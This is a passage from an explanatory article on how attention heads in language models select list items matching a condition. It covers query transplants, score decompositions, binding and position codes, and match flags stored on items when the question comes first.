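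The fruit query should now match the watch, so the heads should copy the watch's value and the model should answer "Watch". A watch is neither a vehicle nor a fruit, so it isn't a correct answer to either question. In 432 of 552 trials (78%), the model ranked the unrelated item above everything else in the list. That item's logit rose by 8.3 on average. In a separate test, the transplant alone succeeded in about 86% of trials, so the extra step seems to reduce the success rate only a little. The researchers used only single-token items, which made the keys easy to exchange.

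The rest of the network still had the normal activations for the peach and the watch, so the wrong answer must have come from what the filter heads matched. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports a similar division in a model that processes images, where the queries contain the request and the keys the layout of the picture.

### Recalling the facts first

The transplants worked less well for nationalities and landmarks than for objects, possibly because the keys contain too little information about where a person is from or where a landmark is. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues put an instruction before the list, such as "Recall the nationality of these people:". The table shows the causality scores.

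| Condition | Model | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Llama-70B | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Country of a landmark | Llama-70B | 0.576 | 0.670 |
| Nationality | Gemma-27B | 0.305 | 0.404 |
| Country of a landmark | Gemma-27B | 0.410 | 0.455 |

With 512 trials per score, only the last of these gains is small enough to be due to chance.

Because the instruction comes before the names, it can change the activations at "Jet Li". It can lead the model to retrieve Jet Li's nationality more strongly, or in an earlier layer, so that it is available when the filter heads compute their keys. The model can't use the instruction to flag the right answer in advance, because the instruction doesn't mention China.

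The stage that fills in facts about each item therefore depends somewhat on context. The model could still answer 96% of select-one prompts when the items' activations came from a neutral text, so context usually matters little. But a famous person has many associations, and nationality may not be prominent among them unless something in the prompt makes it relevant.

The instruction could also have changed the queries, since the final tokens can attend to it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Even with the instruction, at least about a third of the transplants in each row of the table failed.

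### Splitting the score into components

Swapping a whole key shows that it contains what the item is, but not which part of the key matters. One way to find out is to split the query-key product into smaller pieces. Leaving aside normalisation and the rotation for position, a head's score for an item is

score = (h_q W_Q)(h_k W_K)ᵀ = h_q W_QK h_kᵀ

where h_q and h_k are the residual streams at the colon and at the item, W_Q and W_K are the matrices that turn them into a query and a key, and W_QK is the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. In Llama-70B, the residual stream has 8,192 entries but each query and key has only 128. W_QK is therefore a very large matrix that can compare the two tokens in at most 128 independent ways.

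Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique in linear algebra, separates these comparisons. It finds pairs of directions uᵢ and vᵢ, each with a strength σᵢ, such that

score = sum over i of σᵢ (h_q · uᵢ)(h_k · vᵢ)

Each component multiplies how far the colon's residual stream extends along one direction, u, by how far the item's extends along another, v, and scales the product by the component's strength. Suppose the strength is 4, the colon measures 1 along u when the question is about fruit, and the peach measures 1 along v and the bus 0. The component then adds 4 to the peach's score and nothing to the bus's, as in the earlier toy example.

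*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) had used this decomposition to study how heads in GPT-2 pass information to later heads. In a sentence such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", some heads stop a later head from copying "John". Comparing the heads' full matrices gave results too noisy to show which heads interact. But comparing single components showed that one of the 64 in one of these heads matched the later head at 5 standard deviations above the average. Removing the best-matching component from a head generally weakened the later head's preference for "Mary" by 7% to 14%.

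Sen Sharma and colleagues applied the idea to filtering. They trained a mask with a switch for each component instead of each head, so that a transplant could replace only part of a head's query. They trained the mask on objects and tested it on both objects and professions.

| Components transplanted | Objects | Professions |
|---|---|---|
| All those selected in training | 0.627 | 0.420 |
| Only those before layer 52 | 0.811 | 0.773 |
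| Only those in the filter heads | 0.766 | 0.752 |

These scores don't include the averaging over source prompts that added 7 to 10 points to the main results. Without that averaging, whole queries would probably score about 0.78 for objects and 0.75 for professions, which is close to what the selected components of the filter heads score. The rest of the query therefore seems to add little to the choice of item.

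The first row also shows that a learned mask can include components that lower the score. Discarding the components from later layers raised the score for professions by 35 points, and even the score for objects, the condition used in training, rose by 18 points.

### Isolating one feature

SVD finds directions but doesn't label them, so we don't know whether any of the components above stands for "fruit". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a chosen feature and looks for the directions that represent it. It compares how a query interacts with keys that match it on that feature and with keys that don't.

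A small example shows why this works. Suppose that queries and keys have two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for anything else, and the second is 1 or −1 for some unrelated property. A query that looks for fruit is (1, s), a matching key is (1, t), and a non-matching key is (−1, t). The unrelated entry t is the same in both keys. Multiplying each query entry (rows) by each key entry (columns) gives

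```
match          no match         difference
[ 1   t  ]     [ -1   t  ]      [ 2    0 ]
[ s   st ]     [ -s   st ]      [ 2s   0 ]
```

The right-hand column cancels because both keys have the same t. If s is 1 as often as it is −1, the 2s term also averages to zero over many queries. Only the 2 in the top left remains, and it comes from the interaction between "fruit" in the query and "fruit" in the key.

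For real queries and keys, the same calculation is

ΔC = average of q k⁺ᵀ − average of q k⁻ᵀ

where q is a query written as a column, and k⁺ and k⁻ are matching and non-matching keys. The result is the contrastive covariance. Lee and colleagues prove that it isolates the chosen feature under certain assumptions. Let z₁ be the chosen feature and z₂ everything else that the head compares. If the two are independent and average zero, and the keys contain nothing else, then

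ΔC = W_Q B [D, 0; 0, 0] Aᵀ W_Kᵀ

The matrices B and A describe how the residual stream represents the features at the query and at the key. The middle matrix has D as its top left block and zeros elsewhere. D is the average of z₁z₁ᵀ for matching pairs minus the same average for non-matching pairs. The block for z₂ is zero because z₂ contributes equally to both averages.

An SVD of ΔC then gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and the corresponding directions in the keys. To estimate how many dimensions the feature takes up, the researchers count the components needed to account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

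### A test with known features

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small attention heads they had trained themselves, so they knew the right answer. Each head received 16 vectors, each containing two hidden labels and one of ten classes. Another vector, the selector, contained the same two labels as one of the 16 but represented them differently. The head had to find the vector with the matching labels and report its class. Most of the trained heads did this with 99% accuracy.

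The method found the right number of dimensions for both labels as long as the head had enough dimensions to hold them. In one head with 16 dimensions, the first label was three numbers, each 1 or −1, so it had eight possible values. When the researchers plotted the part of the queries and keys that the method had identified, the points clustered at the eight corners of a cube, with matching queries and keys at the same corners.

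They then exchanged only this part between two keys:

new key = old key + P(other key − old key)

Here P is a matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along the identified directions. Exchanging the parts for both labels moved all the attention from the correct vector to the other one. Exchanging randomly chosen parts of the same size had much less effect, except when the two labels took up nearly the whole key, because then almost any exchange of that size swaps nearly the whole key.

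When the two labels together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and the method no longer found the right dimensions. Real models may also use superposition. The method can also group things that the network treats separately. When they had enough dimensions, some heads handled each number in a label independently, although the researchers had defined the label as a single feature.

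### Categories in filter heads

For language models, Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They wrote 2,000 prompts that each listed at least five items from each category and then asked for one category. In each model, they chose the three heads whose attention most favoured the requested items. The Qwen results extend the evidence for filter heads to a third family of models, although selecting heads by attention gives weaker evidence than selecting them by transplant.

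In Llama, ΔC had a single dimension when calculated separately for each of fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. This matches the toy example with one key entry per category, but it is partly a consequence of the method. If every query in the calculation is for fruit, the queries are nearly identical, so ΔC is close to one query multiplied by the difference between the average fruit key and the average non-fruit key. Such a product always has one dimension, however complicated the category is.

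When the researchers plotted queries and keys along the five directions, the queries for each category lined up with the keys for the same category, such as fruit queries with fruit keys. With 13 categories, related ones were close together. Birds were near other animals, and countries were near states and cities.

To test whether the heads use these directions, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 new prompts and swapped the five-dimensional part of the keys between an item in the requested category and an item outside it. If the prompt asked for fruit, for example, an animal's key would receive this part of a fruit's key. Much of the attention moved to the item outside the category, far more than after a swap of five random dimensions. But some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads also match on something that the five directions don't capture.

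This is a more precise version of the key swap because it changes only 5 of a key's 128 dimensions. The experiment measures only where the heads attend, whereas the full key swap also changed the model's answer.

### Position and identity in the same query

The transplants suggested that a filter head's query encodes the condition at least partly separately from the position of the old answer. Lee and colleagues found direct evidence of such a separation in a related task. Each of their prompts lists nine objects in lettered boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, followed by a question such as which box the jam is in.

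A model could find the box in two ways. It could use the jam's position code, an internal label that marks the jam as the second object, and look for the second box. Or it could look for the box with information about jam attached. The researchers chose nine attention heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time and calculated a contrastive covariance for each method.

For the position code, they compared the box in the matching position with the other boxes. They asked about the same object in every prompt and shuffled the order, so only the position varied. For the object's identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the jam with a pen, both in its box and in the question. The box stayed in the same place, so any difference in its key had to come from the object.

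The position code usually took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity nine or ten. Exchanging either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The heads therefore use both methods at once. The exchanges involving position also worked for objects that the researchers had not asked about when they calculated the directions.

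Because the score is a sum, the researchers could also split it for each token:

score = part from position + part from identity + remainder

In one example, identity contributed more than position, perhaps because it takes up more dimensions. The split also showed partial errors that the final attention weights can hide. The position part favoured one wrong box, and the identity part favoured another.

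These heads match an object with its box, so they aren't necessarily filter heads. But the result makes it plausible that a filter head's query could hold "is a fruit" and "first item" in different directions.

### Finding features without choosing them first

A contrastive covariance can find only the features that researchers think to look for. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to describe an activation as a sum of a few features from a large collection. If the residual stream at each token is a sum of features, then a head's score is a sum with one term for each pair of features, one from the query's token and one from the key's.

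They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, using a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". The attention heads responsible matched "Mary" in the query with "the token after Mary" in the key, and separately matched "name of an aunt or uncle" in both the query and the key. So even simple copying can combine several conditions, and picking out the fruit in a list may too.

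This method explains the scores but not the attention weights computed from them. Softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the tokens, so a head may attend to the peach partly because something lowers the scores of the other items. Researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found a pair of query and key components that seems to make several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. If filtering works similarly, part of the condition could be spread over heads whose individual effects are too small to show up in a transplant.

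### Using the query as a classifier

If a query for fruit matches the keys of fruits, it can also serve as a probe, and one that needs no training. Sen Sharma and colleagues collected queries from head 19 in layer 35, the strongest filter head in Llama-70B, using prompts that asked for each of 16 classes of object. To classify an activation h, they turned it into a key with the head's own matrix and chose the class whose query gave the highest product:

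class = the one with the largest q_class · (W_K h)

They tested this on activations from different layers for 238 objects, using the last token when a name had several, and reported strong accuracy. Random guessing among 16 classes would be right about 6% of the time.

Unlike a trained probe, this one can detect only what the filter head itself could match, so its success is better evidence about the head. But the objects came from the same dataset that the researchers had used to find the filter heads, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work on unfamiliar kinds of object. The probe also always assigns one of the 16 classes, even to an activation that fits none of them.

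Because the filter heads attend to the ends of false sentences, the researchers also suggest using them to find errors in a text. Sen Sharma and colleagues put each sentence on its own line, add the question "Which of the above statements are false?" and look at where the filter heads attend from the last token. One of the texts wrongly names Christopher Nolan as the director of *E.T.*

The researchers propose the same approach for finding negative sentences in reviews, such as a complaint about battery life in an otherwise favourable review of a keyboard. They give only two example texts of each kind and don't report how often the heads miss a false or negative sentence or attend to the wrong one. The heads also depend on what the model has learned, so they would probably miss a false statement that the model represents as true.

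## What fails without these heads, and what they pass on

The transplants show that filter heads can redirect the model's choice. To test whether the model needs them for ordinary prompts, Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled them in Llama-70B at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". They let the heads attend only to the start token from there, so the heads could copy nothing from the list or the question to the colon. The heads still worked normally at every other token.

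For each task, the researchers disabled the heads that training had selected for that task. They used 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. As a control, they disabled random heads instead.

| Task | Filter heads disabled | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select one | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select one by letter | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
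| Select first | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select last | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check existence | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model depends heavily on filter heads for the four tasks in which it names an item or its letter, although each set makes up less than 3% of its 5,120 heads. This is stronger evidence than the transplants gave that the model normally uses the route through these heads, because training selected them for the effect of their queries after a transplant, not for whether the model needs them. The researchers disabled each set as a group, so some heads in each set may still be idle in normal use.

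On the letter task, the model got only 2 of 512 prompts right, whereas guessing among the six letters would get about 85 right. It must have either stopped answering with a letter from the list or consistently picked a wrong one. Sen Sharma and colleagues don't report what it answered instead, so part of the drop could come from damage to something other than selection.

Accuracy on counting fell by about 10 points, much more than when random heads were disabled. Filter heads therefore contribute to counting, but the model can usually count without these 64. For existence, the difference from the control could be due to chance. However, the 21 heads disabled in that test had a low causality score even on their own task. A better test would be to disable the 79 select-one heads and then ask the model whether the list contains a fruit.

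### Other kinds of attention head

Transplanting the queries of function vector heads or induction heads rarely changed the model's choice. These heads could still overlap with filter heads or contribute to filtering in another way. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied function vector heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, using prompts that demonstrate a task without naming it, for example by listing words with their opposites.

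To find the heads, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in such prompts so the examples no longer demonstrated anything. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they added the average outputs of the ten most effective heads and called the sum a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream in prompts with no examples raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the same method with 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

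*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of induction head. When a model is about to repeat a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", a token induction head attends to the first token and copies it. A concept induction head attends to the last token, where the meaning of the whole word is usually available, and copies that meaning.

When Feucht and colleagues disabled concept induction heads in Llama-2-7B, the model got worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy text exactly. Without token induction heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. With 32 token induction heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word.

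Sen Sharma and colleagues located 79 heads of each type in Llama-70B and compared them with the filter heads on the select-one task.

| Type of head | Shared with filter heads | Causality score | Accuracy when disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | | 0.863 | 22.5% |
| Function vector | 7 | 0.002 | 88.3% |
| Concept induction | 1 | 0.080 | 98.2% |
| Random | | 0 | 99.6% |

The researchers give no overlap or ablation result for token induction heads.

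The two sets share seven heads, close to what chance would produce given that filter heads and function vector heads both occur mostly in the middle layers. Two random sets of 79 heads from the same 12 layers would share about eight, compared with only about one if they were drawn from the whole model.

The causality score measures only what a head's queries carry. Function vector heads carry the task in their outputs, so they can matter to filtering despite a score near zero. Disabling them lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that these heads may supply other information about the task, such as the form of the answer.

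### A stress test for claims about heads

Researchers have assigned roles to many attention heads, including filter heads. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examines how much evidence such a claim needs and separates four properties. A head is necessary if disabling it harms the behaviour, and decodable if a probe can read the task from its activations. Disabling it is reversible if restoring its original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage. The head's state is transferable if moving it to another prompt makes the model carry out the source prompt's task there.

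Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, dates, clock times, digit properties and number comparison, with 25 prompts for each kind of task. Probes identified the kind of task from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

Clock times in Qwen show that heads can have some of these properties without having all of them. Disabling five heads divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5, but by no more than about 1.6 on any other kind of task. Restoring the most important head's activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. However, the activations Quirke moved from that head carried general information about the source prompt. Moving them from a prompt about adding hours to one about subtracting them raised the probability of the source prompt's answer by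 a factor of about 3.4. The probability rose by a factor of 3.8 when both prompts asked for the same operation, so the first increase is not evidence that the head carried "add".

Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that had the first three properties but not the fourth. In a test on Qwen, a probe could easily detect whether a problem of the form (a ± b) × c used addition or subtraction. But adding the corresponding direction to the residual stream never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials, whether the intended switch was from addition to subtraction or the reverse.

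A failed transfer can also mean that the method isn't sensitive enough. To check this, Quirke added a function vector to Qwen prompts that left the task open, and success rose from 26.7% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the models lack a transferable state.

Filter heads do better on the hardest of these tests. Their transplants work even though the destination prompt explicitly asks for something else, and they change the model's answer, not just its probabilities. General information about the source prompt couldn't easily explain this, because the two lists share no items and the transplant still works when the source list has no valid answer. But one of Quirke's controls is missing. It would move a "vehicle" query into another prompt about vehicles and check that the peach doesn't become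 more likely.

On the other three properties, the evidence is as follows:

- Filter heads are necessary for the select tasks. Quirke also asks whether disabling a head harms one kind of task more than others, and Sen Sharma and colleagues didn't disable filter heads on tasks unrelated to lists.
- The condition is decodable, at least for categories of object, as the probe made from a filter head's queries showed.
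- Nobody has reported a reversal test for filter heads. Its main use is to show at which tokens a head matters, and the ablation already shows that filter heads matter at the last token.

The two studies also differ in ways that could explain their different results. Quirke moved the outputs of at most five heads, while Sen Sharma and colleagues moved the queries of 79. Most of Quirke's tasks also involve calculation. The one closest to filtering is finding the largest or smallest of four numbers, but whether a number is the largest depends on the others, so a head can't identify it by comparing a fixed query with each number separately.

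### The item or its place

After a filter head attends to the peach, it could add either "peach" or "the second item" to the residual stream at the colon. If it adds "the second item", later layers would have to look up the word.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the 79 heads instead of their queries. The two prompts contained the same items in different orders, with different letters as labels. For example, the source prompt might list peach, bus, pen and coat and ask for the fruit, while the destination prompt lists coat, pen, peach and bus and asks for the vehicle. The patch should make the model more likely to choose the peach if the heads pass on the item, or the coat, which is now first, if they pass on the item's position.

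Both became more likely, and so did their letters in the destination prompt. The researchers call the result somewhat inconclusive and suggest that the heads may write both kinds of information. Another possible explanation for the peach's rise is that some of the earlier filter heads pass on the condition itself, which later heads could then use to find the peach in the new list.

### Labels that link things together

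Research on a related problem helps explain how a network could represent "the second item". When a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model has to remember which person goes with which country. Researchers call this binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model adds the same abstract label to both members of a pair:

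activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + person label 1

activation at "France" = vector for France + country label 1

Bob and Thailand each get label 2. The labels for people and countries are different vectors, but the model matches those with the same number. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country whose label matches his.

The researchers tested this in LLaMA-30B, an older Llama model with 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference between the two country labels from 500 examples, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the labels and leave the countries unchanged. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now paired Alice with Thailand. Swapping the labels of the people had the same effect, and swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Using random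 vectors of the same length instead barely lowered accuracy.

These labels don't simply record where a word is in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information for the two people so that they appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. The labels also worked across tasks. Labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the countries task with three pairs, compared with 88% for the countries task's own labels and 33% for guessing.

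In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts that put seven objects in lettered boxes, such as coffee in box Z, a stone in box M and a map in box H. In the model's middle layers, the activations at the box letters were arranged along one direction in the order the boxes appeared in the prompt. The researchers call this position code an ordering ID.

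Moving box Z's activation one step along that direction made the model answer that the box contained the stone, and larger steps changed the answer to later objects. Some steps repeated or skipped an object because each code covers a range of values.

### Looking back for the answer

A position code is useful only if the model can convert it into a word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this, called a lookback, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as a position code. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token alongside some content. The other, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model needs that content. An attention head there uses the pointer in its query, matches it with the address in the key and copies the content.

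The researchers studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds. In Llama-3-70B, an earlier version of the Llama-70B in the list experiments, they found two lookbacks in a row. The first uses the position codes of the character and the container to find the position code of the drink. The second uses that code to retrieve the drink itself.

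To separate the code from the word, they used a destination story in which beer comes first, coffee comes second and the right answer is coffee. In the source story, the answer was the first drink, tea. They patched the residual stream at the final colon, one layer at a time, in 80 pairs of stories:

- Between layers 34 and 52, the patch made the model answer "beer". This isn't the right answer to either prompt, but it is the first drink in the destination story, so the patch must have carried the place.
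- After layer 56, the patch made the model answer "tea", so by then the colon held the word itself.

The strongest filter heads, mostly in layers 28 to 39, could therefore write the position code of the matching item, and heads around layers 52 to 56 could look up the word. That would explain why the output patch favours the item in the same position as the old answer.

But place alone doesn't explain the results of the whole-layer patches on lists, because the item that met the source prompt's condition gained more than the item in the old answer's place. So in list prompts, the residual stream at the colon seems to keep both a place and the condition, which later heads can still apply.

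### Several ways to find the same item

Position codes also become unreliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that the models combine three methods of retrieving bound items.

In one example, the destination prompt has Ann loving ale, Joe loving jam, Pete loving pie and Tim loving tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source prompt has Joe loving ale, Ann loving pie, Pete loving jam and Tim loving tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers patched the residual stream at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer. Each method predicts a different result.

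| What the patch carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The place of the pair, which is second | Jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to one particular item, pie | Pie |

If the patch has no effect, the answer is tea.

With 20 groups of items, the place largely determined the answer when it was near the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers given by Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the place were represented only approximately. The other two methods are more precise and partly compensate for this.

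The causal mask helps determine which of the two routes the model uses. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can include information about "Tim", so when asked what Tim loves, the model can find the drink through his name. The activations at "Tim" can't include information about "tea", which comes later, so when asked who loves tea, the model instead uses a pointer that leads directly to "Tim".

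The researchers combined the three methods in one formula for the score of each group:

score(i) = a · bell(i, p) + b(n) · [i = n] + c(r) · [i = r]

The variable i is the group's place in the list, p is the place the patch carries, n is the group containing the name, and r is the group containing the pointer's item. The function bell is a bell-shaped curve centred on p, and it is wider when p is near the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights a, b and c to the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored about 0.95. Predictions based only on an exact place scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every group was equally likely.

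A pointer to "pie" and the word "pie" itself would lead to the same answer in this experiment. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source prompts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't appear in the destination prompt. Patching just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", so the patch carried a pointer that had nothing to point to in the destination prompt. Patching one layer later did make the model answer "cod".

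This check could help interpret the output patch on filter heads. In that experiment, the source answer was always in the destination list, so the heads could have passed on either the word "peach" or a pointer to it. If the source answer were missing from the destination list, the patch should make it more likely only if the heads pass on the word itself.

Filler text weakens position codes further. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put unrelated sentences between the groups and found that, with 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma 2 2B had almost no usable position information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Retrieval through the bound item also weakened. They suggest that both effects together may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

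## Marks stored on items when the question comes first

Most experiments on filter heads used prompts with the question after the list. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first in both prompts, the transplants almost stopped working, although Llama-70B answers ordinary prompts equally well in either order.

The researchers tried all four combinations of question placement. These are the causality scores for Gemma-27B:

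| Query taken from | Put into a question-last prompt | Put into a question-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question-last prompt | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question-first prompt | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The scores suggest two separate causes. In the top row, the queries all come from the same kind of prompt but succeed only half as often when moved into a question-first prompt, so something in that prompt must be steering the model towards the original answer. In the left column, the destination stays the same, but queries from a question-first prompt succeed less than a quarter as often. These queries must contain less of the condition, or contain it in a form that is harder to use.

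If the two causes acted independently, their effects would multiply, and the score with both present would be about 0.824 × 0.50 × 0.23, or 0.095. The actual score of 0.055 is somewhat lower, but the two effects combined would account for most of the failure.

Llama-70B also shows the second cause. It scored 0.863 when both prompts put the question last and 0.398 when only the destination prompt did, so the queries from its question-first prompts still carry the condition fairly often.

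One possible explanation is that the researchers chose the 79 heads using question-last prompts, and other heads carry the condition when the question comes first. To account for this possibility, they used whole-layer patches, which move whatever any head has written at the end of the prompt. The source prompt again asks for a fruit, and the destination prompt asks for the vehicle in a list that includes a peach and a scooter.

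Patching layers 30 to 55 made the model choose the peach in about 70% of trials when the question came last. When the question came first, the same patch raised the peach's score but never above the scooter's. In both layouts, the patch left the destination prompt's question and list unchanged, so later heads could still read them. But in the question-first prompt, the list items could already contain information about which one was the vehicle.

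### Removing the flags

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that, when the question comes first, the model relies mainly on match flags. This would also explain why moving a query between two question-first prompts has so little effect, since both queries would mean "find the flagged item".

To test the idea, the researchers used the neutral-text replacement in both layouts. This replacement removes any flags, because each item's new activations come from a text with no condition.

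| Position of the question | Accuracy with neutral activations |
|---|---|
| Before the list | 46.09% |
| After the list | 96.06% |

The question-last result is a control. Replacing an item's activations also removes anything else the item picked up from its surroundings, and might put the network into an unusual state. But the same replacement caused a drop of only a few points when the question came last, so these side effects probably don't explain the drop of more than 50 points when it came first.

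The model still did much better than chance, since guessing among five or six items would give 20% or less. The filter heads could produce many of the remaining correct answers, because they can match the condition with the items' ordinary meanings. The model might also store flags at the commas, since a comma after "Peach" can attend to both the peach and the question. The researchers replaced only the items' activations, not the commas'. Tulchinskii and colleagues studied select-and-copy heads that read from the line break after each option, which makes storage at the commas more plausible.

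### Planting a flag on another item

Removing information can show that the model depends on it, but an accuracy score doesn't show what the information was. A stronger test is to put a flag on an item that doesn't meet the condition and see whether the model selects that item.

An example from the slides of Sen Sharma and colleagues uses the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". Suppose that the destination prompt asks for the fruit, so the right answer is the peach. The researchers take each item's activations from a different question-first prompt:

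- The monkey's activations come from a prompt that asks for an animal, so they should contain a flag.
- The watch's activations come from a prompt that asks for furniture, so they should contain none.
- The peach, the truck and the knife also get activations from prompts whose conditions they don't meet.

The monkey is now the only item with a flag, although it isn't a fruit. All five items have activations from another prompt, so that alone doesn't distinguish the monkey.

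The researchers combined this with a patch at the last two tokens. A source prompt asked for the vehicle in the same list, and they copied its residual stream into the destination prompt at one layer at a time. This shows how the outcome depends on the layer:

| Layout | Layer of the patch | Answer without a planted flag | Answer with a flag on the monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | Early | Peach | Monkey |
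| Question first | Late | Truck | Truck |
| Question last | Early | Peach | Peach |
| Question last | Late | Truck | Truck |

An early patch at the end of the prompt has little effect, because later layers can collect the information again from the rest of the prompt. The early results therefore mainly show the effect of the planted flag alone. In question-first prompts, the monkey replaced the peach as the highest-scoring item. In question-last prompts, where the causal mask rules out flags, planting one made almost no difference.

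By the late layers, the final tokens already contain the source prompt's answer, the truck, so the patch carries over that answer regardless of what the items contain. The model must therefore read the flags somewhere between the early and the late layers. Gemma-27B gave broadly similar results.

The selection of the monkey is hard to explain without some kind of flag. The monkey meets neither the destination prompt's condition nor the source prompt's, so a head that matched "fruit" or "vehicle" with the items' meanings should not select it. The prompt that supplied its activations might have made "animal" more prominent in them, but neither question asks for an animal.

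The experiment doesn't show how the model encodes a flag, because the researchers replaced each item's activations as a whole. The flag could be a single direction in the residual stream or a more complicated change spread over several layers. It also isn't clear whether items that fail the test get a "no" flag or no flag.

### Two routes at once

Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the two routes to eager and lazy evaluation in programming. An eager program computes a result as soon as it has the inputs, even if it may never need the result. A lazy program computes a result only when it needs it. Flagging items during reading is eager, and matching them with filter heads at the final colon is lazy.

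The two routes don't exclude each other. In question-first prompts, the filter heads' queries still carry some of the condition, and the whole-layer patch still raises the score of the item that meets the moved condition. A simplified formula shows how the routes could combine:

score of an item = a · [its meaning matches the query] + b · [it has a flag]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and a and b are the strengths of the two routes. In a normal question-first prompt, both terms favour the same item. In a question-last prompt, no item has a flag, so only the first term matters.

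The filter heads' queries still favour the peach, whose new activations still represent a fruit, while the planted flag favours the monkey. The model usually picks the monkey, so b is larger than a in question-first prompts. The filter heads' contribution must also be too weak in many of these prompts to select an item without help, because accuracy fell to 46% when the flags were removed. If the contribution were merely smaller than the flags', the first term would still have favoured the right item, and removing the flags would have done no harm. A weak contribution also fits the low transfer scores for queries taken from such prompts.

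A model could learn both routes because the same weights process every prompt. Text contains questions before and after the material they refer to, and training would reward a method that helps with either order. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model can select a route depending on the information available, though it may not need a special mechanism to do so. In a question-last prompt, the model would have no flags to read. In a question-first prompt, the filter heads might get a weaker query because earlier layers are already processing flags.

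The researchers disabled the filter heads only in question-last prompts. Disabling them in question-first prompts would help separate the routes. If accuracy barely fell, the flags would be enough by themselves, and other heads would have to read them. If it fell sharply, the filter heads might also be the heads that read the flags.

### Correct-answer features in Claude

The flag experiments replace everything an item's activations contain. Kamath and colleagues studied a more specific mark in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using their method of splitting an attention score into pairs of features. They gave the model this question, with the options in lettered lines:

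```
In what year did World War II end?
(A) 1776
(B) 1945
(C) 1865
```

The model answered "B". An earlier version of the analysis had shown that information about "B" travelled from the letter to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended to that letter rather than to "A" or "C".

The new analysis found a fairly small group of heads whose scores depended on correct-answer features, which are active at the tokens of an option that answers the question. These features work much like match flags, with "is the year World War II ended" as the condition. The heads seem to favour correct answers in general, because part of the score comes from the query's bias, which is the same whatever features are active. The score rises further when features at the final token indicate that the model has to answer a multiple-choice question.

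So the query only has to match items the model has marked as correct, and doesn't need to contain "1945" or "end of World War II". Similarly, the RASP program collects flagged items with the same query for every condition.

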